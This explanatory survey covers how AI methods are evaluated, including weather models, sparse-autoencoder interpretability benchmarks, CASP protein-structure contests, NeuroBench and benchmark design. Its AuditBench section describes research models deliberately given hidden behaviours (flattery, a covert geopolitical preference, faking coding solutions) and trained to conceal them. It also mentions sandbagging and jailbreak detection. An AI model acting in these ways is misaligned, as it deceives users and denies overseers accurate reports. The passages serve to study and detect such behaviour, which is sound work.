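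ECMWF developed both models, so it had no obvious reason to favour the new one unfairly, but an outside check is still useful. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared the two operational ensembles' forecasts of wind speed ten metres above the ground at 9,246 weather stations worldwide from July to November 2025. The physics model was substantially better at every range from one to 15 days ahead.

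Part of the reason may be that the learned ensemble has a grid resolution of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based one, so it represents the hills and coastlines that shape local wind in less detail. Consistent with this explanation, when Kocsis and Baran statistically corrected each model's systematic errors, the difference became much smaller and was mostly significant only for the first few days. A national weather service that already corrects its forecasts would therefore lose less accuracy by switching to the learned ensemble than the raw comparison suggests.

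The physics model has kept other advantages. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS predicted too few days with more than 10 millimetres of rain and was less skilful than the physics model at predicting them, though it was better at moderate rain. AIFS also predicted half-cloudy skies too often, while real skies are more often clear or fully overcast. A model that blurs would be expected to have both faults, and both concern weather that people particularly want to know about. AIFS can still predict some extremes. It forecast a record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the physics model did. But this is a single case chosen by its developers, so it is weaker evidence than the rain scores for a full year.

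Researchers have since applied the approach to ocean waves and tropical cyclones. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports wave-height errors about 10% lower than those of ECMWF's operational system, checked against buoys and satellites. An abstract reposted by Human Progress describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned model that predicted the track, strength and size of tropical cyclones from 2023 to 2025 about a day or more further ahead than leading operational models.

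By the definition used here, AIFS is a proven system for most medium-range forecasts, but forecasters still have good reason to consult the physics model for local wind and heavy rain. ECMWF runs the two side by side. AIFS could not work alone, because it was trained on records that ECMWF made by combining observations with its physics model, and each new forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that the physics-based system produces. AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy as the physics model to make a forecast, but that figure does not include the energy used to produce the starting estimate.

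## What did shared tests show about methods for understanding and steering models?

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, can't check their results against a known answer, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. They judged one of their most popular methods, the sparse autoencoder, largely by indirect measures and by whether its results made sense to a person. In 2025 several groups compared it with simpler methods on shared tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better.

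### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning, since it may be high for several unrelated subjects. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model has more concepts than the list has entries, so it stores each concept as a direction (a pattern spread over all the entries) and adds together the few directions that apply to the current token.

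A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that tries to undo this addition. It takes in the activations x, turns them into a much longer list h, and then rebuilds x from h. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The entries of h are the SAE's features, and there are often tens of thousands of them. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the following loss as small as possible:

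loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hⱼ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to describe each token with only a few, typically 20 to 200. People choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, they collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and usually have a language model write a label for it, such as "legal terms". To detect the concept, they can then check whether the feature is active. To steer the model, they can add the feature's direction (its column in W₂) to the activations while the model is generating text. If the label is right, the model should start writing about that concept.

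### Why the features looked convincing

Early SAEs had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers later found interpretable features in much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. These finds were impressive because nobody had told the SAEs to look for those concepts. But with tens of thousands of features to choose from, researchers could fill many pages with clear ones even if most were muddled. Readers also tended to see the texts on which a feature was most active, where its meaning is clearest. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that if you type in an arbitrary sentence, the features that activate don't seem to match a clear explanation.

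*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much can be concluded from a feature that looks sensible. The team trained restricted SAEs, in which every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction. One language model then described each feature, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for a normal SAE and 88% for a restricted one, compared with 50% for guessing. The restricted SAEs even had features for abstract ideas, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

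The handicap was milder than it sounds, because a feature's direction only needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some real concept. When the team kept the directions from changing at all, one type of SAE explained only 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% after normal training, so training does achieve something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Still, a list of sensible features is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model itself uses.

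### AxBench: features against plain instructions

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two Gemma models. Each test used 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features. In the detection test, a method had to detect whether a text contained a concept. Some texts were deliberately hard, using a related word in a different sense.

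In the steering test, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores zero in any category scores zero overall, so one that rambles about the concept but ignores the question gets no credit.

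Difference-in-means, one of the rivals, needs no training. It averages the activations over texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and uses the result as the concept's direction. The linear probe, another rival, is a simple classifier that learns a weight for each activation. The table gives averages over both models. The detection scores are AUCs, like those of the sepsis program, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

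| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (instructions in plain words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with features chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

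On this measure of steering, prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs scored about 0.165 on both.

The detection test was less fair to SAEs. Most rival methods were trained on 144 labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE feature was chosen only by its automatic label. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to pick the best feature, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels caused most of its deficit. Even then, it only matched a program that counts words. Better selection did not help with steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, so a direction that reveals whether a concept is present does not necessarily make the model write about it.

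### Did the usual scores predict usefulness?

Developers of new SAE designs had mostly competed on how accurately an SAE could rebuild the activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could rebuild them perfectly with one active feature at a time by having a separate feature for every possible list of activations, but such an SAE would explain nothing.

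Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem, called feature absorption. An SAE may learn a feature for words that start with S, but training penalizes active features, and the SAE incurs a smaller penalty if a feature specific to one of those words also represents its first letter. The general feature may then be active for 95% of words starting with S but inactive for the other 5% for no apparent reason, which would mislead anyone who relied on its label.

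Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, and found that SAEs that were better at rebuilding activations did not reliably do better on other measures. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns concepts at several levels of generality, was slightly worse than the best designs at rebuilding but came first on five of the eight measures, including absorption. Korznikov and colleagues later confirmed the weakness of the usual rebuilding score on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts. Three of four designs, including Matryoshka, explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts.

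The new measures also had problems. David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) and recommended dropping two measures. Both delete features and check how a classifier's accuracy changes. At some settings, SAEs got worse scores the longer they trained. On artificial data, one of the two measures ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones.

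Both had favoured the Matryoshka design, so its lead is now less certain, although it also won on three other measures. Chanin also compared four variants of that design and found that only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four of the seven measured how well the SAE rebuilt activations. A developer could easily miss a small improvement to an SAE, or see one that wasn't there.

### 113 datasets and a change of priorities

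The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit came from a study of probes, classifiers that read a model's activations to detect a property of a text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The team expected SAE features to help most under difficult conditions, so it tested them with small training sets, rare categories, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

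For the first two conditions, the team imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options did not improve test scores on average. For wrong labels and unfamiliar texts, the team compared SAE probes directly with ordinary ones, because validation data would be a poor guide, and again found no advantage. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99), but scored only 0.64 after the team translated the test texts into French.

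Researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when they read only the last token. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. When the team built one that also used the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing whenever they found a strong baseline, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win".

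Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting users who want help with something harmful. The final test used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. A linear probe on the ordinary activations had an AUC of 0.999. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but noticeably worse on the new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even linear probes lost some accuracy on activations reconstructed by the SAE, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

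The DeepMind team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It said that its own result alone would not have been enough, but other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models. The few clear successes were in rather contrived settings. The team argued that if SAEs were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives. It kept them as one tool among others and expected them to remain useful in some situations.

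### Better labels, better steering

Defenders of SAEs could object that AxBench tested the labels as much as the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, the average steering score was about as high as LoRA's in AxBench.

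This is a large improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is not controlled. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier study, which used the old labels. Prompting did better with the new, simpler labels than with the old ones, so LoRA might have too. Prompting still did better than SAEs when they ran both on the same labels. They also tested features that already had a good match, but the SAE may have no feature for the concept a user wants.

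Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting is somewhat unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. But prompting is the right comparison for someone who wants to control a model, since anyone can write a prompt. Researchers can also use steering to check feature labels. If adding a "baseball" feature makes a model write about baseball, the label is probably right. When scored only on whether the output included the concept, SAEs came close to prompting, so many of the new labels described what the features do. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in products.

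### Searching for what nobody expected

Another defence is that SAEs are for discovery. To train a probe or write a prompt, people must already know which concept they are looking for, but an SAE may reveal one they had not thought of. Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their data this way while preparing it. An SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably also made its linear probes more robust, so the final comparison understates what SAEs contributed.

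Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They first noticed it through an SAE feature, then found that an ordinary probe could also have revealed it. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs may still be more convenient, since they split a pattern into several parts and public websites already offer labels for many features.

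A fair test of discovery needs an answer that the organisers know and the searcher doesn't. Researchers can create such a test by planting a behaviour in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

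An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool had a helper model write the openings of many texts, which the target model then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best tools that used only its inputs and outputs, and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

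SAEs did help in one case. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from many, and a gap this large could occur by chance in one of the 56 models, but the run records show how the features guided the investigator's questions. With the text-completion tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

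An investigator can miss a behaviour even when it has a useful clue. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same features, so a poor result here does not prove that they are uninformative.

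The ranking of tools also depended on how the team had planted the behaviours. Text completion prompts a model to continue documents, so it unsurprisingly worked best on models trained with documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training may be even harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, so tools that examine a model's internals are still worth developing.

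### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Safety benchmarks can also mislead because a more capable model may score higher simply by understanding the questions better, even if its developer did nothing to make it safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) checked how closely safety benchmark scores followed general ability across dozens of models.

A rank correlation illustrates the idea. Rank n models by general ability and again by their safety scores, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks:

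ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models have the same order in both rankings except that the top two swap places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Someone who knew only the capability ranking could predict the safety ranking almost perfectly, so the safety benchmark would add little information about these models.

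*Safetywashing* reports that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general ability and the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper proposes that safety research focus on goals that are measurably separate from general ability.

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general ability. More capable models may be safer in some respects, for example by making fewer factual mistakes about medicines. Some dangers may also be serious enough that developers should measure them whether or not they follow general ability. Researchers can use even a benchmark with a correlation of 0.9 to show that a safety method works, by comparing one model's scores before and after applying the method and checking that its general ability has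 stayed the same.

AuditBench allows this kind of comparison between tools because the same investigator used every tool on the same 56 target models. Comparing its results across years could still mislead people. If a new tool scored higher with a newer investigator, they could not tell from the score which of the two had helped, as with GPT-6 Astra and its harness.

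## Should a field agree on its tests before it judges new methods?

Interpretability researchers built most of their shared tests for sparse autoencoders after the method had become popular. Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins, by contrast, agreed on a test in 1994, when no method could do well on it. When one finally did in 2020, they recognised the advance within months.

### How CASP works

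A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read a chain's sequence quickly, but measuring its shape can take years. Researchers have therefore tried for half a century to calculate the shape from the sequence.

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the methods did much worse in practice, and that some of the successes may have been "postdictions" of structures the researchers already knew. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland responded by starting the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since.

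The organisers ask laboratories for structures that the laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. They release only the sequences, and teams typically have three weeks to send in predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. To help keep the answers secret, the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, currently withholds a structure for eight weeks if the laboratory marks it as a CASP target when depositing it. Outside assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures, and they see each team's number but not its name. Assessors may not compete in the part they assess, and teams must describe their methods if they want recognition, according to *CASP17*, the Protein Structure Prediction Center's web page for the 2026 round.

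The main score is called GDT-TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and check the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82. A prediction that is right for only part of the protein still gets some credit. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues describe a prediction that scores 20 as largely random and one that scores 50 as having the right overall shape. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

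### Slow years, then AlphaFold

The organisers wrote of the first round that "plenty went wrong with these predictions". After the second, The New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores then rose for a few rounds, mainly because teams got better at finding related proteins whose structure was already known. From 2002 to 2016, overall progress largely stalled. The test had not produced a good method, but it made it hard for anyone to pass off a weak one as a breakthrough.

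In 2018 leading groups used neural networks to estimate the distances between amino acids, based on mutations that tend to occur together in related proteins. The best scores on the hardest targets rose from about 40 to over 60. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold came first, although it had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

Its successor, AlphaFold2, had a median score of 92.4 in 2020. Even on the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the best predictions from other teams were below 60. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold2 averaged 2.65 standard deviations above the mean of all teams, while the runner-up averaged 1.00.

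The assessors were suspicious at first. In August 2020, when they knew the AlphaFold2 team only as group 427, one of them said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, had X-ray data for a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade. The answer could not have leaked because nobody knew it. They asked for predictions, and AlphaFold2's allowed them to solve the structure readily. The other teams' predictions had roughly the right shape but too many local errors to be good starting points.

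By the end of that year's conference, Moult could say the problem was solved for single protein chains. The biologists had agreed years before on which proteins to use and how to score them, so they did not have to argue about either, or about whether DeepMind had picked its best cases. SubQ's developers had to answer such questions after their launch, and some are still open.

CASP's contribution to the advance is harder to judge. AlphaFold2 also needed the Protein Data Bank, which would cost an estimated $15 billion to recreate, according to *Common task method*, Renaissance Philanthropy's guide for donors. AlphaFold2 relied on attention, a technique that came from language processing. DeepMind might have built AlphaFold2 without a contest, but other scientists would then have had more reason to doubt it.

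The contest has also refuted claims, made by some researchers after 2020, that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA as well. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 round, which had 42 RNA targets, the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones. Both did badly when there was no related structure to use as a template.

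Claims about what AI can do with proteins are still presented through demonstrations. In late November 2026, AI companies and independent researchers published a series of results in which general-purpose AI agents worked with proteins. Within about a week, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) had tested such agents on a standard set of structure predictions. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures but much worse without it, and they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

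### A common test for brain-inspired computing

Researchers in neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain in software or chips, had no equivalent of CASP. Many of them work on spiking neural networks, whose units send a brief pulse only when enough input has built up. Most units are silent most of the time, so a suitable chip could save a lot of energy. Several studies had found such savings, but on different tasks, so nobody could compare the systems properly.

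*NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common suite of tests for neuromorphic computing. A hundred researchers designed it, from universities and from neuromorphic chip makers such as Intel and SynSense. They left "neuromorphic" undefined because any definition might exclude a promising method. The suite is also open to conventional networks, and a sceptic would first want to see how neuromorphic methods compare with them.

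The suite has two tracks. In the algorithm track, researchers may run a method on any computer, even an unsuitable one. The software records the method's accuracy, memory needs and number of operations. In the system track, researchers measure the speed and energy use of a complete machine. These measurements must include the work of converting ordinary data into pulses, which earlier tests often left out.

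The first results from two of the algorithm tasks differ sharply:

| Task | Conventional network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new spoken words from five examples each | 89.3% correct, 7.9 million operations | 75.3% correct, 73 million operations |
| Predicting a monkey's finger movements from its brain signals | 0.593 (1 is perfect), 3,836 operations | 0.593, 276 operations |

On the first task, the spiking network was less accurate than the conventional network and needed about nine times as many operations, because it ran 200 times per recording. On the second, it matched the conventional network with a fourteenth of the operations. Before the suite existed, supporters and critics of spiking networks could each have published only the result that favored their side.

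The counts favour spiking networks by leaving out the work of updating each unit's internal state, as Yik and colleagues acknowledge. But they also understate the networks' advantage, because a spiking network's operations are simple additions, while a conventional network also has to multiply. Only the system track can show how much energy a machine saves.

### Good ideas with bad early scores

If a field judges every method by a shared test, a good idea may fail that test for years. Researchers had invented most of the components of today's neural networks by 1989, but most of the field didn't accept them as promising until the 2010s, a delay that Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, calls "the lost decades". AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was nearly identical in design to a network from 1989. The older network had about 10,000 adjustable parameters and AlexNet had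 60 million, according to Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. A fair test in the 1990s would have correctly shown that neural networks were not clearly better than their rivals at the time, but it would have been a mistake to treat that result as a final verdict on the idea.

But a shared test also ended the delay. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks it took striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood to change people's minds. Similarly, in DARPA's speech tests of the late 1980s, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" beat a system built on hand-written rules. Without those tests, unpopular methods would have depended even more on the opinions of experts who disliked them.

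Researchers can also reduce the danger by plotting scores against the amount of data or computation, instead of publishing a single number. Suppose an old method makes errors on 20% of questions, and each doubling of computation cuts its errors by a tenth. A new method starts at 30%, but each doubling cuts its errors by a fifth. After three doublings the old method is still ahead, with 14.6% against 15.4%, but after four the new one leads with 12.3% against 13.1%. Researchers who compared them only at the start would have rejected the better method. Such curves do not always continue as expected, so they can justify a larger experiment but can't replace it. Koch and Peterson note that machine learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against training data, but now mostly report accuracy alone in tables.

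### The hardware lottery

Neural networks took so long to succeed partly because of the computers available. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics chips, designed for games and films, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team solved the same problem with two cores and four graphics chips.

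Standard neural networks now have the advantage. Hooker's example of a design that may have lost out is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers, whose dominance may lead chip designers to neglect other ways of generating text. But it also says that researchers make faster progress when they concentrate on methods their machines can run.

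Abolishing shared tests would not remove this bias, because a method that takes a month to train on existing chips looks unattractive with or without a leaderboard. Organisers can assess a method separately from the hardware it runs on, as NeuroBench does, for example by counting operations. A low operation count doesn't guarantee speed, but it could help persuade someone to pay for a suitable chip, which Hooker says typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Organisers who instead run every method on the same hardware, as AlgoPerf did, get a cleaner comparison but should present it as a comparison on that hardware.

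Hooker concedes that nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines, so it is hard to know how many good ideas have failed for lack of suitable hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have failed on any machine.

### Does everyone end up doing the same research?

Koch and Peterson make the broader complaint that reliance on benchmarks helped narrow AI research. They draw on interviews, archives and an analysis of publications up to 2021. Until about 2012, AI researchers worked on many kinds of model, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. After 2013, work on neural networks grew rapidly while work on the others stagnated. If researchers can publish in the best places only by setting a benchmark record, their safest choice is to slightly improve the current record holder. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*,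 a preprint that develops the argument, adds that the reliance on benchmarks and the growth of neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled, and these networks were so hard to understand that people had few other ways to judge them.

As a result, the field gave less attention to models that people can explain or that learn from little data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, lists other problems that Koch attributes to the pursuit of scale, such as privacy violations and high energy use.

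Koch and Peterson's history suggests that benchmarks were not the only cause of the field's loss of variety. From the late 1980s to 2012, the field had both benchmarks and a variety of approaches. That variety shrank when graphics chips and huge datasets gave one approach a large advantage, and when technology companies with plenty of both began to set the agenda. Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarks with much of AI's progress, and they do not claim to know whether a more varied field would have done better.

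Methods at CASP have also become more alike. For the protein that the assessors had failed to solve, 12 of the 20 best-ranked groups in 2020 submitted the output of the same public server, some with minor changes. By 2024 most methods included some version of AlphaFold. But older ideas have come back on the tasks where AlphaFold does badly. In 2024 the most impressive results on antibodies bound to their targets came from a team that combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold, and the best group on RNA also mixed a traditional method with deep learning. Organisers can therefore encourage variety by adding tasks on which the leading method fails. They can also reward more than rank, as CASP does by inviting the teams with the most interesting methods, as well as the most accurate teams, to speak at its conference.

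### Scores as targets, and aims without scores

Once a score brings money or fame, people try to raise the score itself, as companies did with Chatbot Arena. CASP is less vulnerable because each round uses new proteins, so a team cannot fit its method to the answers. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, Erika DeBenedictis, a biologist who runs competitions, wants all competition organisers to be able to generate new data on demand, which would help them detect overfitting. Mike Frumkin, an adviser to the same organisation, says new data would also let organisers correct the test if they find they picked the wrong thing to measure.

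Some aims have no agreed measure. ARC Prize wants its next benchmarks to cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, but it is still working out how to test either. Even in biology, GDT-TS covers only part of the original question, because it measures a static shape and scientists also want to know how a protein folds and how it moves when it meets another molecule.

A field can deal with this by testing the part it knows how to measure and leaving the rest to slower judgement, such as peer review and whether other researchers find the work useful. Testing only part of a problem does harm when people treat that part as the whole. For proteins that change shape, CASP has begun testing predictions without a complete answer key. Assessors calculate what cheaper, less detailed experiments should show if a prediction is right, then compare this with the actual results.

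### Tests that wear out

A field may spend years agreeing on a test that stays useful for only months. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected problems between those dates, but the corrections cannot explain such a rise. ARC-AGI-3 had little room left to measure progress within six months of its release, at least when Astra could keep its private reasoning between moves.

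When scores approach the maximum, a benchmark can no longer separate good systems from better ones. If one model scores 97% and another 99%, the difference may come from a few flawed questions. A perfect score also does not show how much further the ability extends. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations.

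A benchmark is still useful as a record of progress after scores approach the maximum. The rise from 5% to 97.6% is some of the clearest evidence of how fast AI improved in those 14 months. The benchmark may also remain useful for testing smaller models, because researchers can compare a new network design with the old one at a size where both still make plenty of mistakes.

Fields that often introduce new tests need some continuity between them. In CASP, scores for single proteins reached the top of the scale between 2020 and 2024 and stopped rising because the measured structures are slightly uncertain. In 2026 the organisers kept the hard cases, such as very large proteins, and added a category for antibodies and similar immune-system molecules, where deep learning often fails. Where possible, the assessors also score results by the previous round's criteria to see how changing the criteria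 affects the scores.

The results of that round came out at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin that came first in several categories, including immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their answers. A first place shows that this approach beat its rivals in the new category, but not how close its predictions came to the measured structures.

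### More evidence for larger claims

Much of the disagreement about shared tests disappears if researchers ask for different evidence at different stages. Oh argues that the main unit of value in machine learning should be the idea, and that researchers should examine an idea with experiments designed for it instead of demanding a small gain on a leaderboard. This makes sense for a new idea but would be risky for a product, because the people who design the experiment would also have the most to gain from the result, which was the problem with demonstrations.

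The evidence can therefore grow with the claim:

| Claim | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|
| This idea is worth pursuing | A small controlled comparison in which only the idea changes, with the measure chosen beforehand |
| This could replace the standard method | Well-tuned comparisons on shared tests at several sizes, with a gain that persists as the models grow |
| This product is better than what people use now | A trial with real users and real costs, compared with their present way of working |

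A method can pass the first stage without beating the record. A neural network in the 1990s could have passed by learning something that an otherwise similar model could not. At the second stage, model size matters because an advantage can shrink as models grow, or appear only in large ones. The optimiser Muon's lead over AdamW is convincing mainly because it has persisted in large models. Even a large and lasting gain on benchmarks is not enough to pass the third stage, as hospitals learned after buying Epic's sepsis warning system.

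The middle stage of this scheme is a weak point because testing a method at several sizes can cost millions of dollars, and few university groups have that much. A good idea may pass the first stage and go no further because nobody paid for the next experiment. Companies could pay, but Koch and Peterson's interviewees describe them as reluctant to explore when adding data and computation is a safer way to improve. Public funders could close part of this gap by reserving computing time for ideas that have done well in small controlled tests.

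Companies can also abuse the scheme by presenting evidence for a small claim in a way that suggests a large one. If a start-up calls its method "promising" next to a chart of it beating every rival, it has made the large claim, and readers should ask for the kind of evidence that claim requires.

### How to build a suite

No single recipe suits every field, but the experience of CASP, NeuroBench and others suggests a workable order.

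1. Write down which decision the results should inform. A funder choosing between research directions needs different tasks from a hospital choosing a program.
2. Collect tasks from people who use the technology and from supporters of rival methods. Include some on which the established method is known to fail.
3. Run existing methods on every task before the launch, including a very simple one. If they all score close to zero or close to full marks, the task can't yet rank them. If people can do the task, test them as well. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 per 90-minute session.
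4. Choose a few scores that cover cost as well as accuracy, and report them separately. A single total hides the choice of how much accuracy is worth how much energy.
5. Secure a supply of unseen data. CASP gets it almost for free, because laboratories are always measuring new structures. Most fields will have to pay for it.
6. Appoint assessors who do not compete, and have them score entries without knowing who made them.
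7. Number the versions, and decide in advance what will trigger a new one. Score some systems on both the old version and the new one, so that people can connect the results.

A good test suite is hard to fund because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped build it. Renaissance Philanthropy points out that researchers rarely propose an ambitious dataset because they plan around the grants they expect to get, perhaps $500,000 to $1 million. Those who do build one may get less credit than the team that later sets a record on it.

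Not everyone has to agree to a test suite, but some groups can make it worthless by not taking part. The most important are the supporters of competing methods, because a result persuades only people who accepted the test before they knew which method would win. The people who supply the data also have to cooperate. CASP, which tests predictions of unpublished protein structures, would collapse if laboratories published those structures early. Users should confirm that the tasks resemble their own, and funders and journals have to take the results seriously without requiring a record score for funding or publication.

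A powerful sponsor can partly replace agreement among researchers. DARPA chose the tasks for its speech tests itself, and laboratories that wanted its money took part. This is faster than getting a hundred researchers to agree, but the sponsor then defines progress according to its own interests. Where researchers cannot agree on the test conditions, the organisers can run the test under both sets of conditions and label each result, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses.
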